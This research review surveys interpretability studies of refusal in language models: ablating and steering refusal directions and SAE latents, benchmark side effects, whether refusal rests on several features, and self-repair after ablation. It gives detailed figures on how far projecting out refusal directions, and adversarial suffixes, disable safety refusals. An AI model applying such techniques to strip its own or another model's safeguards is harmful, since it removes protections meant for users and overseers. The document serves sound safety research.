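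O'Brien and colleagues say they have no explanation for the losses. They can largely rule out reconstruction error, because they added the error back when steering. Abnormal activations seem the most likely cause. At a token where the latent would have been inactive, clamping it to 12 adds 12 times its decoder direction. The losses were also abrupt, which supports this explanation. In Llama 3.1 8B, raising the clamp by one more step cut the GSM8K score from 60.7% to 7.1%, while MMLU fell only from 59.1% to 53.1%.

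At low values, however, amplifying the refusal latents did little damage to Phi-3 Mini's other abilities. Clamping both latents to 4 cut the success rate of one kind of automated attack from 53.8% to 13.0%, while MMLU fell by 3 points and GSM8K rose by 2. The researchers also tried steering only when a separate classifier had labelled a prompt unsafe. This avoided much of the damage on ordinary questions, because the SAE had no effect on prompts labelled safe.

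In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the latent's SAE score instead of clamping it to a fixed value. MMLU accuracy dropped sharply once the factor exceeded 500. Multiplying a score of zero would have changed nothing, so the latent must have had a positive score on some of these harmless questions. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a sign that the feature is present in safe benchmarks.

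However, this SAE keeps only the 32 highest-scoring latents at each token and sets the rest to zero. A latent whose score needs multiplying by several hundred may normally score too low to be kept. If so, it was already off on most ordinary text, and zeroing it would have had no effect on the same questions. The study tested the latent always on, whereas ablation turns it off, so it cannot show that removing a refusal latent damages a model.

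### Measured losses after removing a direction

Two more recent studies did remove refusal directions and then tested general ability, with very different results. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) studied four open reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Three had learned to reason by imitating larger models, and the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, through reinforcement learning. The researchers projected out a refusal direction and then tested the models on three difficult benchmarks, the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and BBEH Mini (hard reasoning problems).

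Scores fell in ten of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score. For example, a score of 60% would drop to between 57% and 42%. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal in reasoning models is harder to separate from general ability than in ordinary chat models.

*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) provides the contrary evidence. The researchers removed refusal directions from six chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and tested each model on 1,000 MMLU questions. They then repeated the test after removing a random direction instead.

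| Model | Unmodified accuracy | Change after removing refusal direction (points) | Change after removing random direction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7% | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.4% | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2% | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.8% | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 74.7% | −2.1 | +0.1 |

The largest change was a loss of 2.1 points in Qwen3 32B, and four of the six models did slightly better without their refusal direction. With 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so most of the differences are probably noise. Removing a random direction changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points, as expected from the calculation for thousands of dimensions.

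### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The subject matter of the tests explains at most part of the gap. AIME is a mathematics contest, but Arditi and colleagues found almost no change on school mathematics after removing a refusal direction from chat models, so the ablation doesn't generally destroy the ability to calculate. A multiple-choice format doesn't protect a model either, since at least two of the four reasoning models scored lower on GPQA Diamond, which is multiple choice like MMLU. Difficulty may matter more, since a slightly weakened model could still answer easy questions correctly. Some of the losses may also be noise, because AIME has only 30 problems a year and each is worth more than three percentage points.

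Output length is a more promising explanation. Nguyen and colleagues allowed at most four tokens per answer and looked for the first letter from A to D. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and each one becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose an ablation adds a 0.1% chance at each step of a mistake that makes the final answer wrong. Over four steps, the model would lose 0.4% of its correct answers, which a sample of 1,000 questions could not detect. Over 300 steps, it would lose 26%. This overstates the effect, because real models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, but damage too small to measure in one-letter answers could plausibly ruin long chains of reasoning.

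Some ablated reasoning models had trouble finishing their outputs. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B harmful requests before and after removing the same kind of direction as in the benchmark tests. The share of outputs cut off by the token limit rose from 2.4% to 4.1%. That increase is too small to explain benchmark losses of up to 30%, although the benchmark problems may have required longer reasoning than the harmful requests.

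Answer length cannot fully explain the damage, because longer answers do not always suffer more. Arditi and colleagues' models still solved school mathematics problems, which require several written steps. When the second refusal latent was amplified in Phi-3 Mini, accuracy fell by 11 points on MMLU, where the answer is one letter, and by only 6 on GSM8K, where the model shows its working. In Llama 3.1 8B, amplification reduced accuracy more on GSM8K than on MMLU. Both results come from amplification, so they are only weak evidence about ablation.

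The side effects also depend heavily on which direction is removed. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed two refusal directions for each model, one from activations at the end of the prompt and one from activations during the chain of thought. The two generally had low cosine similarity. In GPT-OSS-20B, removing the end-of-prompt direction left 39.9% of outputs on harmful requests unfinished, compared with 4.1% for the chain-of-thought direction, and some of the reasoning looped or became gibberish. The benchmark losses all come from removing chain-of-thought directions. These directions may well include more than refusal, because a model preparing to refuse writes about different things from one working out an answer, and averaging over the whole chain of thought captures those differences.

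In Yeo and colleagues' experiments on Gemma 2 2B, the damage to the model's school mathematics also depended heavily on how they selected the latents.

Nguyen and colleagues set a limit on how far an ablation could shift the model's output probabilities, to avoid directions with side effects. For Gemma 3 12B, no candidate met the limit, but they used one anyway. Ablating it removed a good deal of harmless behaviour along with refusal, yet accuracy on MMLU went from 71.2% to 71.3%. A poorly chosen direction therefore does not necessarily lower an MMLU score. MMLU with four-token answers may also miss damage that other tests would find.

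Their main experiment supports the second reading. They forced models to begin answering harmful requests by supplying the first words of a compliant response, then asked the models whether they had meant what they wrote. They also asked this about responses the models had written freely. Llama 3.1 8B answered yes 27.6 percentage points more often for its free responses than for the forced ones. Removing the refusal direction reduced this gap to zero, but removing a random direction also reduced it, to an average of 10.9 points across ten directions. In Qwen3 14B, removing a random direction closed the gap about as completely as removing the refusal direction did.

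Removing a random direction had hardly affected either model's MMLU score, so an ablation can substantially change a model's behaviour while barely changing its score on a standard knowledge test. The change in behaviour is also hard to reconcile with the geometric estimate, which would predict that removing a random direction does almost nothing. Perhaps some behaviours depend on small differences between activations, so even a slight disturbance could change them, whereas the right answer to a multiple-choice question usually has a wider margin over the alternatives.

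Both studies tested Qwen3 8B. Its MMLU score rose by 0.7 points in one, while at least one of its three reasoning scores fell in the other. The studies used different directions and different tests, so even this comparison doesn't establish why the results differ. A more direct test would be to ablate one direction from one model and then give it the same questions twice, with and without room to reason. Yamaguchi and colleagues also compared each ablated model only with its unmodified version. They didn't ablate a random direction for comparison, so the losses they found could have occurred because removing any direction disrupts long reasoning, rather than because reasoning and refusal are specially connected.

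The most likely explanation so far is a combination of long outputs and less selective directions. The flat MMLU scores show that removing a refusal direction doesn't necessarily erase a chat model's knowledge, but they are much weaker evidence that the model can still use that knowledge over several pages of reasoning.

### Removing French, and other selective ablations

A multiple-choice test can also miss a complete loss of one ability. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026), an ICML paper, reports that ablating a single French-specific latent in Google's Gemma 3 suppressed the model's production of French. The model could still understand French, and its MMLU performance was intact. The paper concludes that such interventions affect what a model tends to say but leave its knowledge in place.

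This is good evidence that an ablation can be selective, since one latent controlled one kind of output and ablating it didn't degrade everything else. But someone who had tested this model only on MMLU would have concluded that the ablation did nothing. If removing a refusal latent stopped a model from writing French, poetry or working code, MMLU might not detect it either.

Removing many latents at once does not always cause general damage. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on a classifier that predicted people's professions from the activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M. Gender matched profession perfectly in the training data, so the classifier had learned to rely on gender. A human annotator read descriptions of the 67 latents that influenced its output and zeroed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the group with the worst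 results rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. Zeroing 55 latents at random left it at 24.4%. However, the annotator knew what to look for, and predicting a profession is a much simpler task for a model than writing text.

Suppressing refusal can even raise a score. Shi and colleagues also report an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. When the experimenters added harmful intent to the questions, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the level of guessing. Steering against a single refusal latent raised it to 93%. Evidently, the model still had the knowledge it needed, but the refusal feature had kept it from giving the right answers. The experimenters did not test whether the steering harmed anything else.

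## Is refusal spread over several features?

Ablating a single feature will not stop a model from refusing if several features can each trigger a refusal, even if the ablation leaves the model's abilities intact. Researchers disagree about whether models work this way, partly because they use the phrase "several refusal directions" to mean different things.

Two directions may be separated by a large angle, or they may carry different information. For example, one might track whether a request is dangerous, and the other whether the model is about to decline. Neither difference implies that each direction can produce a refusal without the other, which is the only case in which ablating one of them would fail to stop refusals.

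Suppose a model represents refusal along one direction s, and the topics of weapons and fraud along t₁ and t₂. All three are perpendicular and have length 1. Subtracting average activations gives r₁ = s + t₁ for weapons requests and r₂ = s + t₂ for fraud requests. The cosine similarity of r₁ and r₂ is 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees. These two "refusal directions" carry different information, but refusal depends on s alone.

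### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B Chat. Seven concern content, including hate speech, crime, unqualified professional advice and harmless requests that the model refuses by mistake. The other four cover ill-posed requests, which are incomplete, have no definite answer, need an ability the model lacks, or treat the model as human.

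In Gemma, the cosine similarities of the 55 pairs of directions average 0.55 and range from −0.06 to 0.92. Joad and colleagues call 0.4 to 0.6 typical, though only about a third of the pairs fall in that range. The directions for hate speech and crime nearly coincide, while those for mistaken refusals and incomplete requests are almost perpendicular. Sampling chance does not explain the differences, because directions from separate samples of the same category had an average similarity of at least 0.95. But the example of weapons and fraud also gives a value near 0.5, so the geometry is compatible with one refusal component mixed with eleven sets of other differences.

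Steering results are also consistent with this. Adding any of the 11 directions strongly enough made Gemma refuse nearly everything, including harmless prompts. This similarity is partly a ceiling effect, because at a lower strength Gemma refused between 38% and 82% of harmless prompts, depending on the direction. The choice of direction also changed how Gemma refused. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, it replied that it was an AI and not a person under the direction derived from requests that treat it as human. Under the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it did not understand.

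Ablation gave much less uniform results. Joad and colleagues projected each direction out at every layer, then measured the share of previously refused prompts that the model no longer refused.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least effective category | 0.9% | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| Most effective category | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| General safety category | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
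| Mixed direction | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Joad and colleagues describe the mixed direction as drawn from all 11 categories, and they take its success as a sign of a shared refusal component. The example shows how a shared component could produce this result. Projecting out r₁ leaves a fraud request with half of its component along s, so the model might well still refuse. Averaging over many categories instead shrinks the topic parts relative to s, and projecting out that average removes s completely from requests in any of those categories.

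However, the example also predicts that ablating a category's own direction will stop refusals in that category, and in Gemma it rarely did. Ablating each of the four directions for ill-posed requests stopped between 0% and 4.7% of the refusals of such requests.

The low figures for the general safety direction are even stranger because Joad and colleagues also report that ablating a "safety-derived" direction removes most refusals of harmful requests. Ablating it stopped 95.7% of content refusals in Gemma, 92.4% in Qwen and 64.5% in Llama, which agrees much better with Arditi and colleagues' success with single directions. Gemma still refused at most 15% of prompts in each content category, but 34% to 45% in each ill-posed one. Joad and colleagues do not say which direction they used, but it was probably another direction computed from a different selection of the same number of prompts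 from the same dataset.

Two selections of 64 prompts from the same dataset gave two different directions for Gemma. Across all the test prompts, ablating one stopped 1.8% of refusals, while ablating the other stopped 75.8%. A failed ablation may therefore mean only that the researchers chose a poor direction. Arditi and colleagues avoided this problem by testing many candidate directions and keeping the best.

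The figures for the mixed direction are also less reliable than they appear. In the more detailed results, the same percentages are the best outcomes of other ways of selecting prompts, and Qwen's 87.1% comes from a direction computed from a single dataset. Directions built by drawing a few prompts from each category in turn stopped an average of 35.0% of refusals in Qwen, 37.9% in Llama and 45.8% in Gemma.

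The refusals that an effective direction fails to stop are better evidence for separate mechanisms. In Gemma, the direction stopped 95.7% of content refusals but only 25.0% of refusals of ill-posed requests. The gap was smaller in Qwen (92.4% against 75.7%) and Llama (64.5% against 53.3%). At least in Gemma, declining a dangerous request and declining an impossible one seem to depend on partly different features.

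### Dangerous requests and questions about the system prompt

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found a similar division with SAE latents. They compared Gemma 2 9B's refusals to help with dangerous requests with its refusals to disclose its system prompt or other hidden instructions. For each kind of refusal, they ranked the latents by how much more active each was on the relevant prompts than on ordinary questions, and zeroed the top 250.

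| Latents zeroed | Dangerous requests refused | Questions about itself refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 250 linked to harmful content | 55% | 100% |
| 250 linked to self-reference | 95% | 35% |

Zeroing random latents changed nothing, and the model kept answering ordinary questions in every condition. The two sets of latents therefore had largely separate effects.

However, each cell of the experiment had only 10 to 20 prompts. A refusal rate of 55% corresponds to 11 refusals out of 20, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 34% to 74%. Khindkar and Povarova also performed the ablation in only one model.

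They also counted refusals by matching phrases, which overstates the change in behaviour. After the ablation, a judge model still classed 70% of the responses to dangerous requests as refusals and another 5% as deflections. For questions about the system prompt, formal refusals fell from 65% to 40% while deflections rose from 35% to 50%, so the model still avoided 90% of these questions but deflected more often.

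In another test, Khindkar and Povarova added the harmful-content direction while Gemma answered questions about itself. Its use of safety-related phrases rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while adding a random direction of the same size gave at most 2.16. The model still declined most questions, but now on the grounds that answering could cause harm. The list of phrases included stock refusals such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase reflects more formulaic wording. The result nonetheless supports Joad and colleagues' finding that refusal directions carry information about how a model declines.

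The evidence that either set of latents can cause a refusal by itself is weaker. Clamping the harm-linked latents to the values they usually take on dangerous requests made Gemma refuse 8 of 50 harmless questions. For example, it declined to explain how to learn Spanish, which it called "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". The self-reference latents produced 7 refusals out of 50, and random latents produced none in 150 attempts.

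### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Refusing a dangerous request may involve more than one feature, because the model has to detect the danger before it can decline on that ground. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for these two steps by recording activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting markers.

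At the end of the instruction, a model's activations seem to reflect whether the request is harmful. By the end of the prompt, they seem to reflect whether the model will refuse. The evidence comes from the model's mistakes. Harmful requests that it went on to accept had activations close to those of other harmful requests at the first position, but closer to those of accepted harmless requests at the second. Harmless requests that it wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. Zhao and colleagues report that the directions computed at the two positions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

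Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to tell the two apart. After a harmless instruction, they asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

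The change to "Certainly" is strong evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than promote refusal, because a direction that only promoted refusal would have favoured "No". The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret, because the model might have answered "No" either as the correct answer for a harmless instruction or as a refusal.

A detector based on the harmfulness activations also worked on some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. The activations therefore often contained information about harm even when the model complied. A model that has lost its refusal direction may likewise answer a request while still representing it as harmful.

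Yeo and colleagues used SAE latents to look for the link between the two steps. They selected the latents that mattered most for refusal in each of seven categories of harmful request. They called the latents common to all seven categories the "refusal" set (7 latents in Gemma 2 2B and 10 in Llama 3.1 8B) and the rest the "harm" sets. Setting the harm latents to negative values reduced the activity of the refusal latents by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, whereas doing the same to random sets 100 times as large reduced it by 5% and 19%.

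This suggests that harm latents feed into refusal latents, though about half of the refusal latents' activity remained. In Llama, suppressing the harm latents alone did little to stop refusal, while suppressing the refusal latents was much more effective. But the labels depend on how often a latent recurs, not on what it represents, so a latent that responds to danger in general would recur in all seven categories and be labeled a refusal latent.

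Yeo and colleagues' results on jailbreaks agree with Zhao and colleagues' work, at least in Llama. They compared each harmful request disguised by adversarial phrasing with an openly harmful version that the model refused. When the disguise worked, Llama's refusal latents were 40% less active than for the open version, but its harm latents were only 10% less active. In Gemma, the reductions were 73% for refusal and 49% for harm, so the disguise also concealed much of the harm.

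If recognition and refusal are successive steps, ablating either one should stop the refusal, or at least weaken it. To be protected against this, a model would need a second route from the request to the refusal that does not pass through the ablated feature.

### Concept cones and independent directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for directions that control refusal in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They trained these directions with gradient descent rather than computing them by subtracting average activations. The training aimed for directions that make refusal more likely when added and, when projected out, make the model answer harmful requests without changing its behaviour on harmless ones.

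Removing a trained direction had smaller side effects than removing an averaged one. On the TruthfulQA benchmark, Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 unmodified, 52.8 with the averaged direction removed and 56.7 with the trained direction removed. Across seven models, the drop in score was on average 40% smaller with the trained directions.

The researchers then looked for whole regions in which every direction has the required properties. They call such a region a concept cone. Let b₁, …, b_N be perpendicular unit vectors. The N-dimensional cone contains every combination

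λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. In two dimensions, this is the quarter of the plane between b₁ and b₂. Negative values are not allowed because they could push against refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. They checked each cone by ablating 256 directions sampled from it. As dimensions were added, the least effective directions became weaker, but less so in larger models. This may be because larger models have wider residual streams, with 5,120 dimensions in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

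The existence of a refusal cone, which contains infinitely many directions, does not rule out a single refusal feature. Suppose refusal depends on one direction s that runs through the middle of an N-dimensional cone. Each edge bᵢ then has a cosine similarity of 1/√N with s. Adding bᵢ pushes the activation towards refusal, and projecting it out reduces the component along s by a fraction 1/N, which is 20% with five dimensions. A reduction of about that size may be enough to stop most refusals. Galichin and colleagues disabled most refusals in Gemma 2 2B with a direction whose similarity to the averaged refusal direction was 0.51, which by the same calculation removes about 26%.

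A direction perpendicular to the averaged refusal direction would be harder to explain in this way. Wollschläger and colleagues found one that also controls refusal, but perpendicular directions can still affect each other. If r and v are perpendicular, then projecting v out of an activation x leaves the component along r unchanged:

r·(x − (v·x)v) = r·x

This holds only at the point of ablation. The next layer receives the altered activation and may add a different amount along r. Suppose a layer measures the component along v and, if it is positive, adds that amount along r. An activation of 3v + r then becomes 3v + 4r. If the researcher removes v first, the layer receives only r and adds nothing, so the component along r is 1 instead of 4. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this kind of interaction. Ablating either their perpendicular direction or the averaged one weakened the other in later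 layers.

They therefore introduced a stricter condition, called representational independence. Two directions r and v satisfy it if, at every layer considered,

cos(x, r) = cos(x with v ablated, r)

cos(x, v) = cos(x with r ablated, v)

where "x with v ablated" is the activation that the model produces at that layer when v has been projected out all along. In other words, removing one direction must not change how strongly the activations express the other. In practice, the researchers trained directions to keep the differences small on harmful requests, at the last token of the prompt.

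They found several directions that were nearly independent of the averaged direction and of each other. Ablating any one of them stopped more refusals than ablating a random direction, though each successive direction was less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together worked better than removing one, and removing four or more worked better than removing the averaged direction. Combining averaged directions from different layers brought no such improvement. Text in the prompt can also suppress at least one of the independent directions. Adversarial suffixes that did so succeeded on 36% of harmful requests, about as often as ablating the direction.

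This is the best evidence that refusal of harmful requests has several separable parts, but those parts can be independent without being redundant. Suppose a later layer triggers refusal when the components along r and v add up to more than 5, and a harmful request gives 3 for each. Removing either component leaves 3 and stops the refusal, even though neither affects the other. In a redundant model, a value of 3 along either direction would be enough, so the model would still refuse after one was removed. The experiments look more like the additive case, because each ablation weakened refusal and several together weakened it further. Redundancy might still exist in latents that activate only after an ablation, or in models whose developers deliberately train for it.

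Wollschläger and colleagues trained every direction towards the same example responses, which they had produced by steering with the averaged refusal direction or ablating it. They acknowledge that this may have prevented them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They also cannot rule out refusal directions outside the cones.

### Could the SAE be responsible for the split?

Refusal may appear to be spread over many latents because the SAE divided a single feature among them, which researchers call feature splitting. SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction with little latent activity, and it does not require one latent per model feature. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with exactly two underlying features. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents scored better on the training objective than the best dictionary of two.

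A related problem, called absorption, occurs when one feature is present only if another is. Suppose a model represents harm along (1, 0) and weapons along (0, 1), and every weapons request in the data is harmful. A request about poison has activation (1, 0), and a request about weapons has (1, 1). SAE A has latents with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), while SAE B has latents with directions (1, 0) and (1, 1).

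| | Poison request | Weapons request |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Active latents in SAE A | Latent 1 | Latents 1 and 2 |
| Active latents in SAE B | Latent 1 | Latent 2 |
| After zeroing latent 1 in SAE A | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| After zeroing latent 1 in SAE B | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

Both SAEs reconstruct both activations perfectly, but on the weapons request the activation strengths add up to 2 in SAE A and only 1 in SAE B, so training favours SAE B. (If decoder directions must have length 1, the total for SAE B is 1.41, still less than 2.) Zeroing latent 1 in SAE B removes harm from the poison request but not from the weapons request. A researcher might conclude that the model has two harm features when it has only one. Projecting out the direction (1, 0) would remove harm from both requests, whichever SAE the direction came from.

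Absorption also occurs in SAEs trained on real models. Shi and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma 2 2B that marks words beginning with S but stays inactive on the word "short". Another latent, which responds to "short", carries the information about its first letter. Zeroing this second latent on "short" sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, while zeroing any other latent had little effect. The published tests of absorption in trained models cover only spelling, so nobody has established how often it affects latents for refusal.

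Joad and colleagues' account of a shared core and a specialised tail also depends on an SAE. For each of the 11 categories, they listed the 1,000 of the SAE's 16,384 latents whose activation frequency was most skewed towards refused harmful prompts over answered harmless ones. Between 878 and 893 latents, depending on the layer, appeared in all 11 lists. Others, such as latents for short expressions of confusion or for legal disclaimers, appeared in only one or a few. They think the core explains why steering along different directions has similar effects, while the tail accounts for differences in style.

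The size of the core is doubtful because each list contains 1,000 latents. Khindkar and Povarova used an SAE with about 16,000 latents on the same Gemma model, and only about 91 were active at a typical token. Many of the latents in each list probably do little to distinguish refusals from answers, and some may never be active on these prompts. If those inactive latents tied with a score of zero, the ranking could have put the same ones in every list. The overlap among the latents that matter for refusal may be much smaller.

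Another difficulty is that two SAEs may not contain the same latents. The two large ones for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, but Shi and colleagues report that in another pair, with only 3,072 latents each, 94% of the first SAE's latents had a close match in the second. The pairs differed in more than size, so these figures do not show that larger SAEs are always less stable.

Shi and colleagues also review experiments in which individual latents changed between training runs while the space spanned by groups of them stayed much the same. If the same is true of refusal, the number of SAE latents for refusal is weak evidence of how many refusal features the model has.

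The sceptical explanation also fits Khindkar and Povarova's ablations. Suppose Gemma has a single refusal feature, and the SAE has split it into one latent for dangerous requests and another for questions about the system prompt. Zeroing either latent would stop refusals only for its type of prompt, because it is inactive on the other type. Their results roughly match this pattern, so they cannot establish on their own that the model has two mechanisms. Projecting out the combined contribution of the harm-linked latents, including on prompts where those latents are inactive, would be a better test.

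The SAE cannot account for all of the apparent spread, though. Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal without one, and Wollschläger and colleagues' independent directions and Joad and colleagues' 11 category directions did not require one either. The direction that stopped 95.7% of Gemma's content refusals but only 25.0% of its refusals of ill-posed requests was computed from averages, and the researchers projected it out regardless of which latents were active. The model itself therefore seems to have some division between kinds of refusal. For harmful requests alone, there is much weaker evidence that several features can each sustain refusal, because removing one well-chosen direction usually stops most of those refusals.

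## Do other components take over after an ablation?

Even if a refusal depends on a single component of a model, removing that component may not stop the refusal, because every later layer then receives a different input, and some of them may produce output that compensates for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. It happens within one forward pass and requires no retraining.

### Measuring compensation

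A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Because the final residual stream is a sum, researchers can calculate how much of a token's logit comes straight from one component's output. This is the component's direct effect. They can also replace that output, let the later layers run on the altered stream, and measure how far the logit moves, which is the total effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair by comparing the two:

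self-repair = change in logit − change in the component's direct effect

Suppose an attention head adds 2.0 to the logit of "I", a common first word of a refusal, and an ablation reduces that contribution to zero. If nothing else changed, the logit would fall by 2.0. Instead it falls by 0.6. Self-repair is the difference, 1.4, or 70% of the head's contribution. The odds of "I" against a single rival token are divided by 1.8 instead of 7.4. Measuring only the total effect would therefore make the head seem less than a third as important as its direct effect suggests.

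### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first known case came from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went shopping, John handed a drink to". The model nearly always gives the right name (here Mary) a higher logit than the wrong one, with an average gap of 3.56. Three heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. The researchers replaced these heads' outputs with averages from similar sentences about unrelated people, which removes the information about who is involved. To their surprise, the gap shrank by only 5%.

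Other heads were now copying the name. Wang and colleagues picked out the eight with the largest direct effect after the ablation and called them backup name movers. Four had already behaved much like name movers in the intact model. The other four varied, and one of them attended more to the wrong name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that testing heads one at a time is a poor way to find such backups, because they rank near the bottom in the intact model and near the top once the name movers are ablated.

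Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that required a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. On each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

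"The Hydra Effect" tested whether removing a layer lowers the logit of the model's preferred token by at least the layer's direct effect. This was the expected result, because the removal can also disrupt later layers that rely on the missing output. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less. In the paper's examples, removing an attention layer made one later attention layer contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the drop in the logit.

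The comparison works less well in some parts of a network than in others. Removing an early layer had a large total effect even though its direct effect was almost zero, because early layers mostly supply information that later layers process. A refusal feature in the middle of a model may also act largely through later layers. Its direct effect would then be a poor guide to how much refusal should be lost when it is removed, and the formula would not measure how much of that loss the model had made up for.

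Both of these studies used narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda instead tested individual attention heads on ordinary text, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In Pythia-1B, for example, they replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the effect over a million tokens. Because a head does little on most tokens, they also looked separately at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was greatest. The model compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers, but seldom completely.

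The amount of compensation varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so removing a helpful head raised the logit of the correct token. For some heads with a sizeable direct effect, that effect had no clear relation to the total effect of removing the head. A figure such as 70% is therefore an average over many prompts, and is of little use for predicting the result of a particular ablation.

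### Rescaling and erasure

Rushing and Nanda found compensation even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, which have no attention or MLP layer after them. The only thing left that could respond was the final LayerNorm, a step that divides the residual stream by a factor S, proportional to its length, before the model computes the logits. An ablation usually shortens the stream, because a head's output tends to point the same way as the rest. The new factor S′ is then smaller than S, and everything that remains counts for more:

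change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

For the head that contributes 2.0, suppose the token's full logit is 12 and S/S′ is 1.05. The first term is then +0.6 and the second is −2.1, so the logit falls by 1.5 instead of 2.0. The drop is a quarter smaller even though no other component has changed its output.

Across many layers, this rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average. How often the residual stream's norm falls also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in a small model, it fell on 91% of the selected tokens when they replaced the head's output with output from unrelated text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros.

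The final LayerNorm's rescaling probably can't restore a refusal, because dividing every logit by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, apart from the effect of small constant offsets. If an ablation had changed the most likely first word from "I" to "Sure" before this rescaling, the final LayerNorm would make the model more confident in "Sure". Similar rescaling earlier in the network could have less predictable effects, since later layers process its output further.

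The other mechanism involves neurons that counteract earlier components. Suppose our head adds 2.0 to a logit and a later neuron, responding to the head, subtracts 1.4, for a combined contribution of 0.6. If the head is removed, the neuron no longer subtracts anything, so the logit falls by only 0.6. Rushing and Nanda call the neuron's normal behaviour erasure and its disappearance anti-erasure.

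A few neurons often account for much of the compensation after an attention head is ablated. The last MLP layer of Llama 7B has 11,008 neurons, and the one that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons involved changed with the prompt. For a head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the tokens with the most compensation.

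Anti-erasure and a true backup can give exactly the same measurements:

| | Head, before and after | Later components, before and after | Sum, before and after | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A backup takes over | 2.0 → 0 | 0 → 1.4 | 2.0 → 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Opposition disappears | 2.0 → 0 | −1.4 → 0 | 0.6 → 0 | 1.4 |

The logit falls by 0.6 in both rows. Most of the support for refusal survives the ablation when there is a backup, but none survives when opposition disappears. In the second case, these components no longer contribute anything, so if the model still refuses, something else must be causing the refusal.

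### Has anything switched on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent self-repair is mostly opposition that was already present before the ablation. They asked four chat models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether simple statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons in steps and measured how much 81 later neurons and similar units contributed to the verdict at each step.

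If λ is the strength of the signal, with 1 for the intact model, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal of the opposite answer, the contribution of a later unit was roughly

contribution = b + γλ

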